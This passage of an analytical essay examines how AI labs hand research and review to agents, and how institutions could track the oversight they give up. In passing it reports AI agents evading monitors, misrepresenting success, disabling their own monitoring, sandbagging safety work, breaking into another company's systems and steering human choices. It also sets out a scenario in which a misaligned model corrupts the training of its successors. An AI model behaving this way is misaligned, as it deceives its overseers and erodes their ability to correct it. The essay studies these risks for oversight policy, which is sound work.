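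Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, measures how much research AI leads, using a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the "AI collaborates" level, agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "AI leads", they complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, but did none of it fully autonomously.

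According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and agents had done them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Claude graded its own share of the work. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the scale is too coarse to show that agents became 26 times as independent. If many tasks were just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it.

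Pistillo and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they write in their summary that companies are increasingly handing off decisions about safety and deployment. By definition, a person still approves the result of an AI-led task. Later in the same report, they call decision-making the least advanced of the three transfers.

The figures on review come from two monitoring systems. One checks actions before agents carry them out. In August, it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about 0.002%, or roughly 20,000. The other checks the transcripts of finished sessions and flags about 100,000 a week. Other models filter and summarise these, and people read about 50 a week. The second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so it must check 50 to 100 million a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone, and people read at most one in a million of those.

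Reviewing fifty transcripts a week may be enough if real problems are very rare and the filter ranks them first. But if 1% of the flagged transcripts contained a real problem, there would be 1,000 of these a week, and people would see at most 50. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that it hadn't extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review.

People could also read more transcripts than they do. At 15 minutes each, 50 transcripts would take 12.5 hours, about a third of one person's working week. Ten full-time reviewers could read 1,600 a week. Some transcripts take much longer, but Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, so the number 50 reflects a staffing choice as well as a limit on human attention.

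### How one transfer leads to the next

Agents produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the study's estimates of how long people would need to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 hours for marketing staff, 43 for finance staff, and 424 for engineers and researchers, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

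These estimates exaggerate the burden, because nobody needs to read every note an agent makes while writing a program. Still, The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A manager in this position can hire more reviewers, accept less code, or have a second agent check the first one's work. The second agent is probably the cheapest option and doesn't slow anyone down. Anthropic's employees already have agents review other agents' output and sort those agents' requests for attention. Tasks like these, which the study calls "meta-work", grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions.

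Once agents do the work and most of the review, finished results accumulate until a person decides what to do next. That person probably relies on an agent's summary, so the agents can gain effective control of the decision even if the rule about who decides stays the same. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than 86% suggests, but the result gives reason to doubt that a person's approval is an independent check.

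In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction. Letting the agents propose the next direction too would look like a small step from there, but it would have been a very large step from how people did research two years earlier.

### The cost of waiting for people

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. If an agent works for two hours and waits two hours at each of four human checks, the task takes ten hours. Without the checks, it would take two hours, which is five times as fast.

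In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the time and a company eliminates a share r of the waiting, the work speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − rw).

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show how the slow parts of a computation limit its overall speed. It also explains why the last checks look the most expensive:

| Checks left | Hours per task | Increase in speed from removing the latest check |
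|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | |
| 3 | 8 | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% |

Every check takes the same two hours, but removing the first makes the work 25% faster, while removing the last doubles its speed. Managers who compare each proposal with the current arrangement will therefore see a stronger case for removing each check than for removing the one before. But the last check may have become more valuable, because no other person will catch what it misses.

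A company could gain at most a factor of five, and the real gain is probably much smaller. The 80% figure doesn't show why the agents were waiting. An agent that works for three hours and 45 minutes, asks a question at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m. has spent 80% of that time waiting, even if the answer took a minute. If the figure includes nights and weekends, much of the waiting has little to do with how long people spend on checks. Agents also spend some of the time waiting for information that only a person could supply, such as what that person wanted.

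The figure covers only interactive sessions, as Dominguez (2026) notes in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, so it excludes agents that run without a person directing them. One employee may also direct several agents, and can be fully occupied while most of them wait. An idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, and Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

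Faster agents also don't speed up research progress by the same factor, because experiments still need time and computing power. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that work other than coding limits the gains from faster coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else speeds up, even instant coding can only double the output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that making research staff five times as fast would roughly double the overall rate of progress.

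Doubling its rate of progress would give a company a huge advantage over a competitor. Suppose two equally advanced companies each keep a human check that delays their next model by a month. If one drops the check, it gains a month's lead, and the other has to drop it too to catch up. Each company therefore has a reason to drop the check whatever the other does, but if both do, neither gains a lead and both lose a safeguard.

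The pressure is stronger if a lead can become permanent. Anthropic wrote in May that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". An Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on slowing frontier development. That would make sense if each company finds it hard to slow down alone.

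Companies can sometimes resist this pressure. OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026). But a gradual loss of oversight may never give managers the obvious reason to stop that a serious incident does.

### How a misaligned system could affect its successors

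Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI system with the wrong goals helps to build a more capable system with the same problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes a similar danger, that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or corrupt the training of later models. The argument needs five premises:

1. A company unknowingly gives research work to a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.
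2. The agent can influence how the company trains or tests the next model.
3. The agent uses that influence to pass on its goals or to hide the next model's faults.
4. The attempt works, and neither monitors nor people stop it.
5. The next model is more capable and does the same to its own successor.

There is good evidence that the first premise could be true. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from one that its researchers had trained to be misaligned. Agents also misbehave in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success, each in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions. But an agent that lies about a failed test may just be trying to finish its task, without having a lasting goal that it would want a successor to share.

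The second premise has the strongest support, because companies have already delegated the work it describes. Agents generate and filter training data, supply some of the rewards that shape a model's behaviour, and summarise the results of safety tests.

Evidence for the third premise is indirect. Pistillo and colleagues give no example of an agent trying to pass its goals on to a later model. However, OpenAI's agents have disabled their own monitoring, and the company has reported a case of covert underperformance on safety research tasks. METR judged in May that companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments".

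They also give no example of such an attempt succeeding, so the fourth premise rests mostly on known weaknesses in oversight. A monitor may share blind spots with the agents it watches, and the companies haven't published tests of how well human reviewers catch what the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this by planting faults. The fifth premise is partly a forecast. Newer models are usually more capable, but a company might discover the problem in any generation and retrain from an earlier, sound model.

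The conclusion depends heavily on how likely each premise is. Suppose each of the first four has a 50% chance of being true if the ones before it are. A cycle would then have about a 6% chance of starting in any one generation of models and, if generations are independent, about a 48% chance of starting at some point in ten. If each premise has only a 20% chance, the ten-generation figure falls to 1.6%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the size of the risk is unknown, though the argument shows it is worth guarding against.

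Companies could also lose control without misaligned agents. As agents take over more abstract tasks, people may stop understanding why a line of research exists, and then they can't judge whether it should continue. This could happen with only the first two kinds of transfer if people are also short of time.

### The safeguards that remain

Senior staff still decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues mention chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. A misaligned agent would also have to get its successor past these people. But they can stop a bad release only if they learn about the problem, and agents help run and summarise the tests that these staff rely on. Human approval therefore works best when some of the evidence comes from people who have examined the model themselves.

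Delegating review can also increase oversight. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records for tests in which a model had reached the open internet. The search found four such evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. At ten minutes per transcript, the same search would have taken people about 40,000 working years. Without automatic review, nearly all of these transcripts would have gone unread, so Anthropic gave up very little human checking by using it.

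Even when a monitor catches a problem quickly, people may be slow to stop it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that, which is a long time for an agent that can act every few seconds.

Companies also publish assessments of their own risks, some of them embarrassing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August assessment, its filters for bioweapons content were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. A company that wanted only to look safe would probably not have volunteered this. But the disclosure also shows that a safeguard can be missing for most of a year even at a company that takes such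 risks seriously. Outsiders still depend on the company to decide what to disclose.

### METR's reviews and Anthropic's acceleration threshold

METR has checked several of Anthropic's assessments. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

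In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August report. Pistillo and colleagues cite this review for Anthropic's acknowledgement that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". If an agent could use one of them, a clean monitoring record would be weaker evidence that it is safe, and so a weaker reason to give it more authority.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. At that pace, an annual review of agents' permissions would have to deal with about as much improvement as two years used to bring.

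Anthropic had earlier estimated that this kind of help would double its overall progress only if staff productivity rose about ten times as much as it had so far. METR's finding makes that estimate look too cautious but doesn't directly refute it, because improvement on well-specified tasks isn't the same as overall progress.

METR had access to internal data, but readers can't fully check its conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. A planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

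Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which applies if the company observes or expects such progress. In a securities filing on 2 November, Anthropic said it might soon meet this threshold.

Letting a forecast count is sensible, since a company that waits for proof may have delegated much more of its research by the time the proof comes. Anthropic also wrote the threshold down before the acceleration arrived, an advantage the warfarin committee lacked. It is less clear what crossing the threshold changes. Anthropic has said that it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it hasn't said which decisions. Until it does, the company could hand one of them to an agent without breaking any public commitment.

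## When delegated authority can no longer be taken back

An AI company that hands a research decision to an agent usually keeps the right to take it back. The hospital in the warfarin example also kept that right, because its committee could vote at any meeting to have doctors choose every dose again. But if the doctors have lost the skill after five years without working out a warfarin dose, or the hospital no longer employs enough of them, the committee may be unable to use its right. *Practical reversibility* is whether people could in fact resume a delegated task.

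*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The committee's vote only sets a goal. To achieve it, the hospital needs enough skilled staff, information they can understand, and alternatives that still work, and it must be able to withstand the interruption.

### A week without the system

Suppose a breast-screening department loses its AI system for a week because the supplier's servers fail. It normally screens 1,000 women a week the way the Swedish MASAI trial did, with one radiologist reading most mammograms and two reading the tenth that the AI rates riskiest. At the trial's rates, this takes about 1,150 readings a week, compared with about 2,070 if two radiologists read every mammogram. The department has let some radiologists go since it bought the software, and those who remain can do 1,300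 readings a week.

If two radiologists read every mammogram during the outage, they will get through about 630 women's mammograms and leave 370 waiting. Once the software returns, those 370 will need about 430 readings. The department can fit in 150 extra readings a week, so it will clear the backlog in about three weeks.

Alternatively, one radiologist could read each mammogram, which the remaining staff can manage. Double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, and MASAI's AI-supported reading found 1.4 more per 1,000 than double reading. The department might therefore find about two fewer cancers that week than usual. The three-week delay is probably the better choice, since women go about two years between screenings. A warfarin patient can't wait three weeks for a dose, so the same outage would be much harder for a ward to manage if it relied on the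 dosing tool.

These figures assume the radiologists are as good without the software as they were before it arrived. They still read every mammogram, so they have stayed in practice, but newer staff may never have worked without a risk score. The department also needs records that make sense without the software. If last year's entry is only "score 3, no action", a radiologist has no written finding to compare with the new image. The old program for sharing out mammograms must also still run. A neighbouring hospital could lend radiologists, unless it uses the same supplier and has the same problem.

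The number of people needed rises quickly as a system takes over more of the work. If it has cut human work by a share s, taking the whole task back means doing

1 / (1 − s)

times as much work as people do now. MASAI's 44% cut gives a factor of 1.8. The Spanish screening study, in which software cleared low-risk mammograms alone, cut the work by 63.6%, which gives 2.7. Going from a 90% cut to a 95% cut looks like a small step, but it doubles the factor from 10 to 20.

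### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on whether experienced doctors lose skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors did both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years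 of experience.

Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the AI wasn't the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed appointments for people on their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, an omission that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which may partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good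 months.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures done with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before they had the AI. That difference could be chance, or the doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI's help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The last explanation would account for part of the fall without any loss of skill. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure as before. Sánchez classes the study as an early signal, which seems right.

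A larger follow-up found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
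|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. Any loss may therefore wear off once doctors work without AI for a while. That would help a hospital that withdraws a system permanently more than one with a sudden outage, whose doctors would be more like the Polish ones.

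But even regular use of AI doesn't always lead to a decline in skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, covers three years at one centre. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates kept improving in procedures without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. General experience gained over the three years could have hidden a small loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

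### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something unusual has happened. But the operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work, and practises even less as the machine improves.

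Bainbridge also saw that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience. A hospital might therefore manage a week without its AI system in the first year but not ten years later, after the doctors who had worked without it have retired, even if the system and its permissions haven't changed.

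In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than its user can examine them, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user then works through fewer problems and gradually loses the knowledge needed to notice a bad plan.

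They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward agents for confident, oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder. The next version could then get more approvals without doing better work.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the loss of skill is large or permanent. Some of their evidence is programmers' own accounts and early brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. The argument is also weaker for people who still do the whole task, such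 as radiologists who read every mammogram.

One of their remedies is to have people regularly work without AI. If the screening department did this one day in ten, its radiologists would do about 8% more readings, which they could just manage. But without the software on those days, the department would find about seven fewer cancers a year, at MASAI's detection rates. Practising on old mammograms would avoid that harm, though it would take extra time and might feel less like real work.

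### Gradual disempowerment

A hospital that has lost a skill can hire people from one that hasn't. If every hospital delegates the same task, there may be nobody left to hire, even though each hospital could have reversed its own decision at the time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of worry to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

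1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
3. AI that replaces people reduces this need and weakens people's influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
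5. Losing influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

The second premise is easiest to see in the state. Governments need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate people and help them prosper. They also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things that people want. Culture has a similar limit, because a belief that destroyed all its followers would have nobody left to spread it, but AI systems could remove that limit by continuing to spread the belief.

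As an example of the fifth premise, suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. The payments replace the lost wages, but citizens now depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer depends on them for taxes. The companies can also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep their taxes low.

The third premise is a forecast, and economic history gives some reason to doubt it. Workers' share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, despite enormous automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly all mental work. If so, the share's past stability is weak evidence that it will last.

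### Objections and replies

One objection is that people could lose their wages and still own the companies, land and data centres. It accepts that AI reduces the need for human work but denies the sixth premise, that people would then lose command of resources. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might become richer while their share of economic power shrinks. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position.

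Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AI systems that answer to nobody control the rest. If people's wealth grows by 5% a year and the AI systems' wealth by 10%, people will be almost 19 times as rich after 60 years, but their share will have fallen to 36%. This result depends on AI systems controlling wealth of their own, which governments could forbid. Even then, owners might not understand the decisions AI makes for their companies, so they would keep formal authority over the companies but lose effective authority. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable as they lost influence, so their example is much better evidence that people could lose influence than that they could lose their livelihoods.

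*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, argues that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. This challenges the third premise, because people could still deliberately influence the state even if it no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections may continue while politicians rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain what they mean. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also warns that law and AI agents could evolve together in a way that disempowers people.

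The comparison with oil states only partly supports this reply. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it was already one when it found oil. Votes may therefore protect people best where institutions are strong before the state stops needing their taxes.

A third objection is that AI systems which do what people want could warn them that they were losing influence, and people could then change course before the losses went as far as the sixth premise describes. This objection doesn't dispute the first five premises. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society as a whole can drift away from what people want even while every AI system follows its instructions correctly. A warning also doesn't remove the competitive pressure on companies to drop human checks.

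But AI might help with that too, for example by making it easier for companies to negotiate and enforce a common rule. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. The objection is therefore a reason to think permanent disempowerment is less likely, but it doesn't rule it out.

Finally, societies have escaped harmful dependencies before, which counts against the claim that the losses would be permanent. Countries stopped using leaded petrol in cars and most of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, although large industries had relied on both. But in both cases, engineers had working substitutes, and the cost of switching was bearable. Kulveit and colleagues add that in every past case, institutions still needed people. Even a brutal government needed workers and soldiers, which limited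 how far it could ignore them.

If that is right, past recoveries are weak evidence that a society that no longer needs people could recover. But we can't conclude from history that it couldn't, either, because no such society has existed. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect some loss of influence if AI replaces most human work, but weaker reasons to think that nobody could ever restore it, especially if some people can still run essential services without AI.

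## Review rules that measure against a fixed starting point

An institution has a better chance of taking back control if it notices early how much it has handed over. To see this, it can compare each proposal with the original arrangement as well as the latest one. In the earlier example, a rule that tolerates a loss of one percentage point per change could allow forty approvals to lower the catch rate from 90% to 50%. If the institution also sets a fixed floor of 85%, it can approve the first five changes. It refuses the sixth because that would lower the rate to 84%, even though the sixth does no more damage than any of the first five.

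Many real rules fall between these two. Reviewers add up the changes since the last full review and reset the total after each full review. The last column of the table shows the result if the institution allows a loss of five points between full reviews and every full review ends in approval.

| Changes proposed | At most 1 point below the latest rate | Never below 85% | At most 5 points below the last full review |
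|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 85% | 85%, no full review yet |
| 6 | 84% | 85%, sixth change refused | 84%, after one full review |
| 12 | 78% | 85% | 78%, after two |
| 40 | 50% | 85% | 50%, after six |

If the count restarts, the limit allows as much decline as having no limit, but someone has to review several changes together six times along the way.

Measuring from a fixed baseline also makes a decline easier to detect. About 200 test cases before and 200 after would usually be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, while detecting a one-point fall would take far more.

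### Changes to a medical device

New medical devices can reach the US market through a chain of comparisons, each between one product and another. A different rule applies when a manufacturer changes its own product. Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the manufacturer compares the changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared, even if it has made several smaller changes since. It must apply again if the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if they amount to a major change in what the device is for. The new application should also describe earlier changes that didn't require an application, if they concern matters the original application covered.

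The guidance leaves most software changes to a companion document, but it covers software labelling. A company that relabelled an X-ray tool from "highlights suspicious areas" to "issues final reports" would almost certainly have to apply again. If the radiologists using the tool gradually became less attentive, that wouldn't count as a change, because the device itself would be the same.

It is hard to tell how well the rule works because manufacturers decide whether their changes have reached the threshold and keep the reasoning in their own files, which FDA inspectors can ask to see. The agency tried to revise the rule in 2011. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), the industry objected that the number of applications would grow exponentially, and Congress withdrew the revision in 2012. The count also restarts with every clearance, as in the last column of the table.

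Since the end of 2022, the FDA has also had explicit legal power to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what results it will accept, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without applying again. This suits AI software that developers retrain on new data. It lets reviewers judge a whole series of changes before the first one happens, but they have to do so without evidence from the later versions.

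The law includes one safeguard against drift. If a manufacturer later seeks clearance for another device because it is similar to one already cleared, it may compare the new device only with the version the FDA cleared before the planned changes, so a series of planned updates can't create a new starting point for the next product.

### Air-quality increments

US air-pollution law has a limit closer to the fixed floor. Some places have air much cleaner than the national standards require, and without a further rule, new factories could pollute it up to the national limit. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* explains how the agency prevents this. Each area has a baseline, generally the concentration of a pollutant when the first company applied for a major permit there. The *increment* is the total increase allowed above that baseline.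 National limits still apply, so an area that starts close to one can't use its whole increment.

For nitrogen dioxide, the increment in most areas is 25 micrograms per cubic metre, as a yearly average. If the baseline is 20, the concentration may rise to 45, well below the national limit of about 100. Four factories that each add 6 micrograms use up 24 of the 25. A fifth identical factory can't get a permit unless somebody reduces emissions elsewhere. The federal regulations on eCFR apply the same limit to state governments, which must show that a change to their pollution plans won't exceed it. Loosening a rule therefore counts towards the total, just as building a factory does. An institution could likewise count each check it removes from an AI system, along with each new task it gives the system.

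*Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2006) reviewed the programme's first 30 years and found that, in practice, regulators rarely measured the baseline or wrote it down. Companies objected to monitoring the air for a year before they could apply for a permit, and the EPA often agreed that computer models were enough. A federal court ruled in 1979 that Congress had required real measurements. In 1996, the EPA argued that 15 years of trying had "not been fruitful of results" and proposed letting permitting authorities waive the requirement, though it apparently never adopted the proposal.

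Without measurements, regulators estimate how much of the increment is left by adding up emissions since the baseline date. If they omit or underestimate a source, the total comes out too low. A hospital would have the same problem if it estimated its catch rate by subtracting the expected effect of every approved change, because the estimate would miss a slow decline in reviewers' attention that nobody had approved. It needs to test its reviewers before the first change, since it can't measure the baseline later.

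Stensvaag also describes how the EPA's permitting manual excuses an applicant from a projected violation that its own emissions don't significantly cause. Without this exemption, a tiny source could be refused a permit because of its neighbours' emissions. But the exemption reintroduces the original problem, because many sources that are each too small to matter can together cause a violation. He concludes that the EPA ran the programme to maximise industrial growth, and he proposes bringing back explicit ceilings.

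### Splitting a project to avoid review

A limit on large changes gives people a reason to propose small ones. European Union law requires governments to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them, but lets them set size thresholds for some types. Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country using such thresholds must make sure developers can't escape assessment by splitting a project up. No peat project in Ireland had been assessed, which Ireland didn't deny, although small-scale extraction had become industrial and was destroying valuable bogs.

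The court applied similar reasoning to Salzburg airport in 2013. Austria required an assessment of airport extensions only if they would add at least 20,000 flights a year. The court rejected that threshold and held that authorities may have to consider an earlier extension together with a new one. Otherwise, an airport could grow without limit through extensions that each added 19,000 flights.

Even under these rulings, a government can assess a project, find that it will do serious harm and in many cases still approve it. The rulings also depend on somebody going to court, and similar cases kept arriving for more than a decade, which suggests that the first ruling didn't end the practice. In a 2011 case about Brussels airport, the court held that renewing an airport's operating permit isn't a "project" if it involves no physical works. Greater use of the same runways could therefore escape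 assessment, much as a rise from 20 to 200 orders per doctor could escape review by a medication committee. However, the court added that if earlier works had wrongly avoided assessment, the missed assessment could be done at the renewal.

A hospital could adopt a version of the anti-splitting rule by treating all proposals for the same AI system within two years as one proposal. A department head could still get around this by buying a second system, so the rule would also have to cover systems that do related work or that the same people check.

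### Privacy budgets

Computer scientists have a mathematically proven way to limit how much private information leaks in total over many disclosures. Suppose a health agency answers statistical questions about a database of patients. A single answer, such as the number of patients with HIV in a town, reveals almost nothing about any one patient, but someone who asks enough questions can work out who has the disease. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what the answers reveal together by adding random noise to each one.

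Take two databases that are identical except for one person's data. A method of answering has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible answers S,

P(answer in S, with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, without it).

If ε is 0.1, including someone's data can make an answer at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely. An observer who sees the answer therefore learns very little about whether that person is in the database. If the agency answers ten such questions, the factors multiply:

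(e^0.1)^10 = e^1 ≈ 2.72.

Multiplying the factors means adding the epsilons, which is called *basic composition*. Ten queries at 0.1 therefore use up a budget of 1, and an agency with that budget must refuse the eleventh, however harmless it looks. The sum is an upper limit and can be much too cautious. Under a later theorem, 1,000 queries at 0.01 use about 1.8 instead of 10, if the agency accepts roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the stronger guarantee fails.

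Even a mathematically proven limit fails to cap the total if it keeps resetting. Jun Tang and colleagues reported in 2017 that Apple's data collection on Macs allowed a privacy loss of up to 16 a day and reset the limit daily, so the loss could reach 480 over 30 days. Apple disputed their findings.

### Whether authority can be counted

If an institution gave each AI system an authority budget, with one point for every new task and three for every check removed, the total could far understate the harm. Adding up losses is cautious for privacy because privacy loss has a single unit and a theorem guarantees that the true loss won't exceed the sum. Authority has no such unit or theorem. In the earlier example of 20 classes of decision, a reviewer who assigned each class 0.1 units of harm would record a total of 2, but the actual harm was 40 because the classes made one another more dangerous.

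The points are also arbitrary. A tool that drafts orders for ten drugs while a doctor signs each one would use ten points, while a tool that orders a single drug with no checks might use seven. The second tool uses fewer points but doesn't have less authority in any useful sense. A department could therefore remove an important check and stay within its budget by giving up drafting permissions that hardly matter.

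It seems better to set separate limits on things that people can count. The hospital with the warfarin tool might require a full review if any of these happened:

- More than a quarter of orders go out without a person seeing them first.
- A doctor has more than 40 orders to check in a shift.
- Reviewers catch fewer than 85% of known faults in a test.
- The staff on duty could no longer take over all dosing within a day.

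With four separate limits, a committee wouldn't have to decide how many orders are worth one point of catch rate. But an arrangement could stay just inside all four and still be worse than anyone intended, because a tired doctor and a weak fallback are more dangerous together. So the hospital would also need to compare the whole arrangement with the original one, perhaps every year, even if the arrangement hadn't reached any limit.

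### Triggers in Anthropic's safety policy

AI companies release series of models, each somewhat more capable than the one before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last model that had undergone one. A model met this test if its effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) had risen fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

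Suppose each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The fourth has about five times as much as the last assessed model, so it needs a full assessment, even though no model came close to four times its predecessor. The count then starts again from that model. Restarting does less harm here than in the FDA's system, because the assessment itself used a fixed standard. Anthropic asked whether the model was approaching particular dangerous abilities, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, not merely whether it resembled the previous model.

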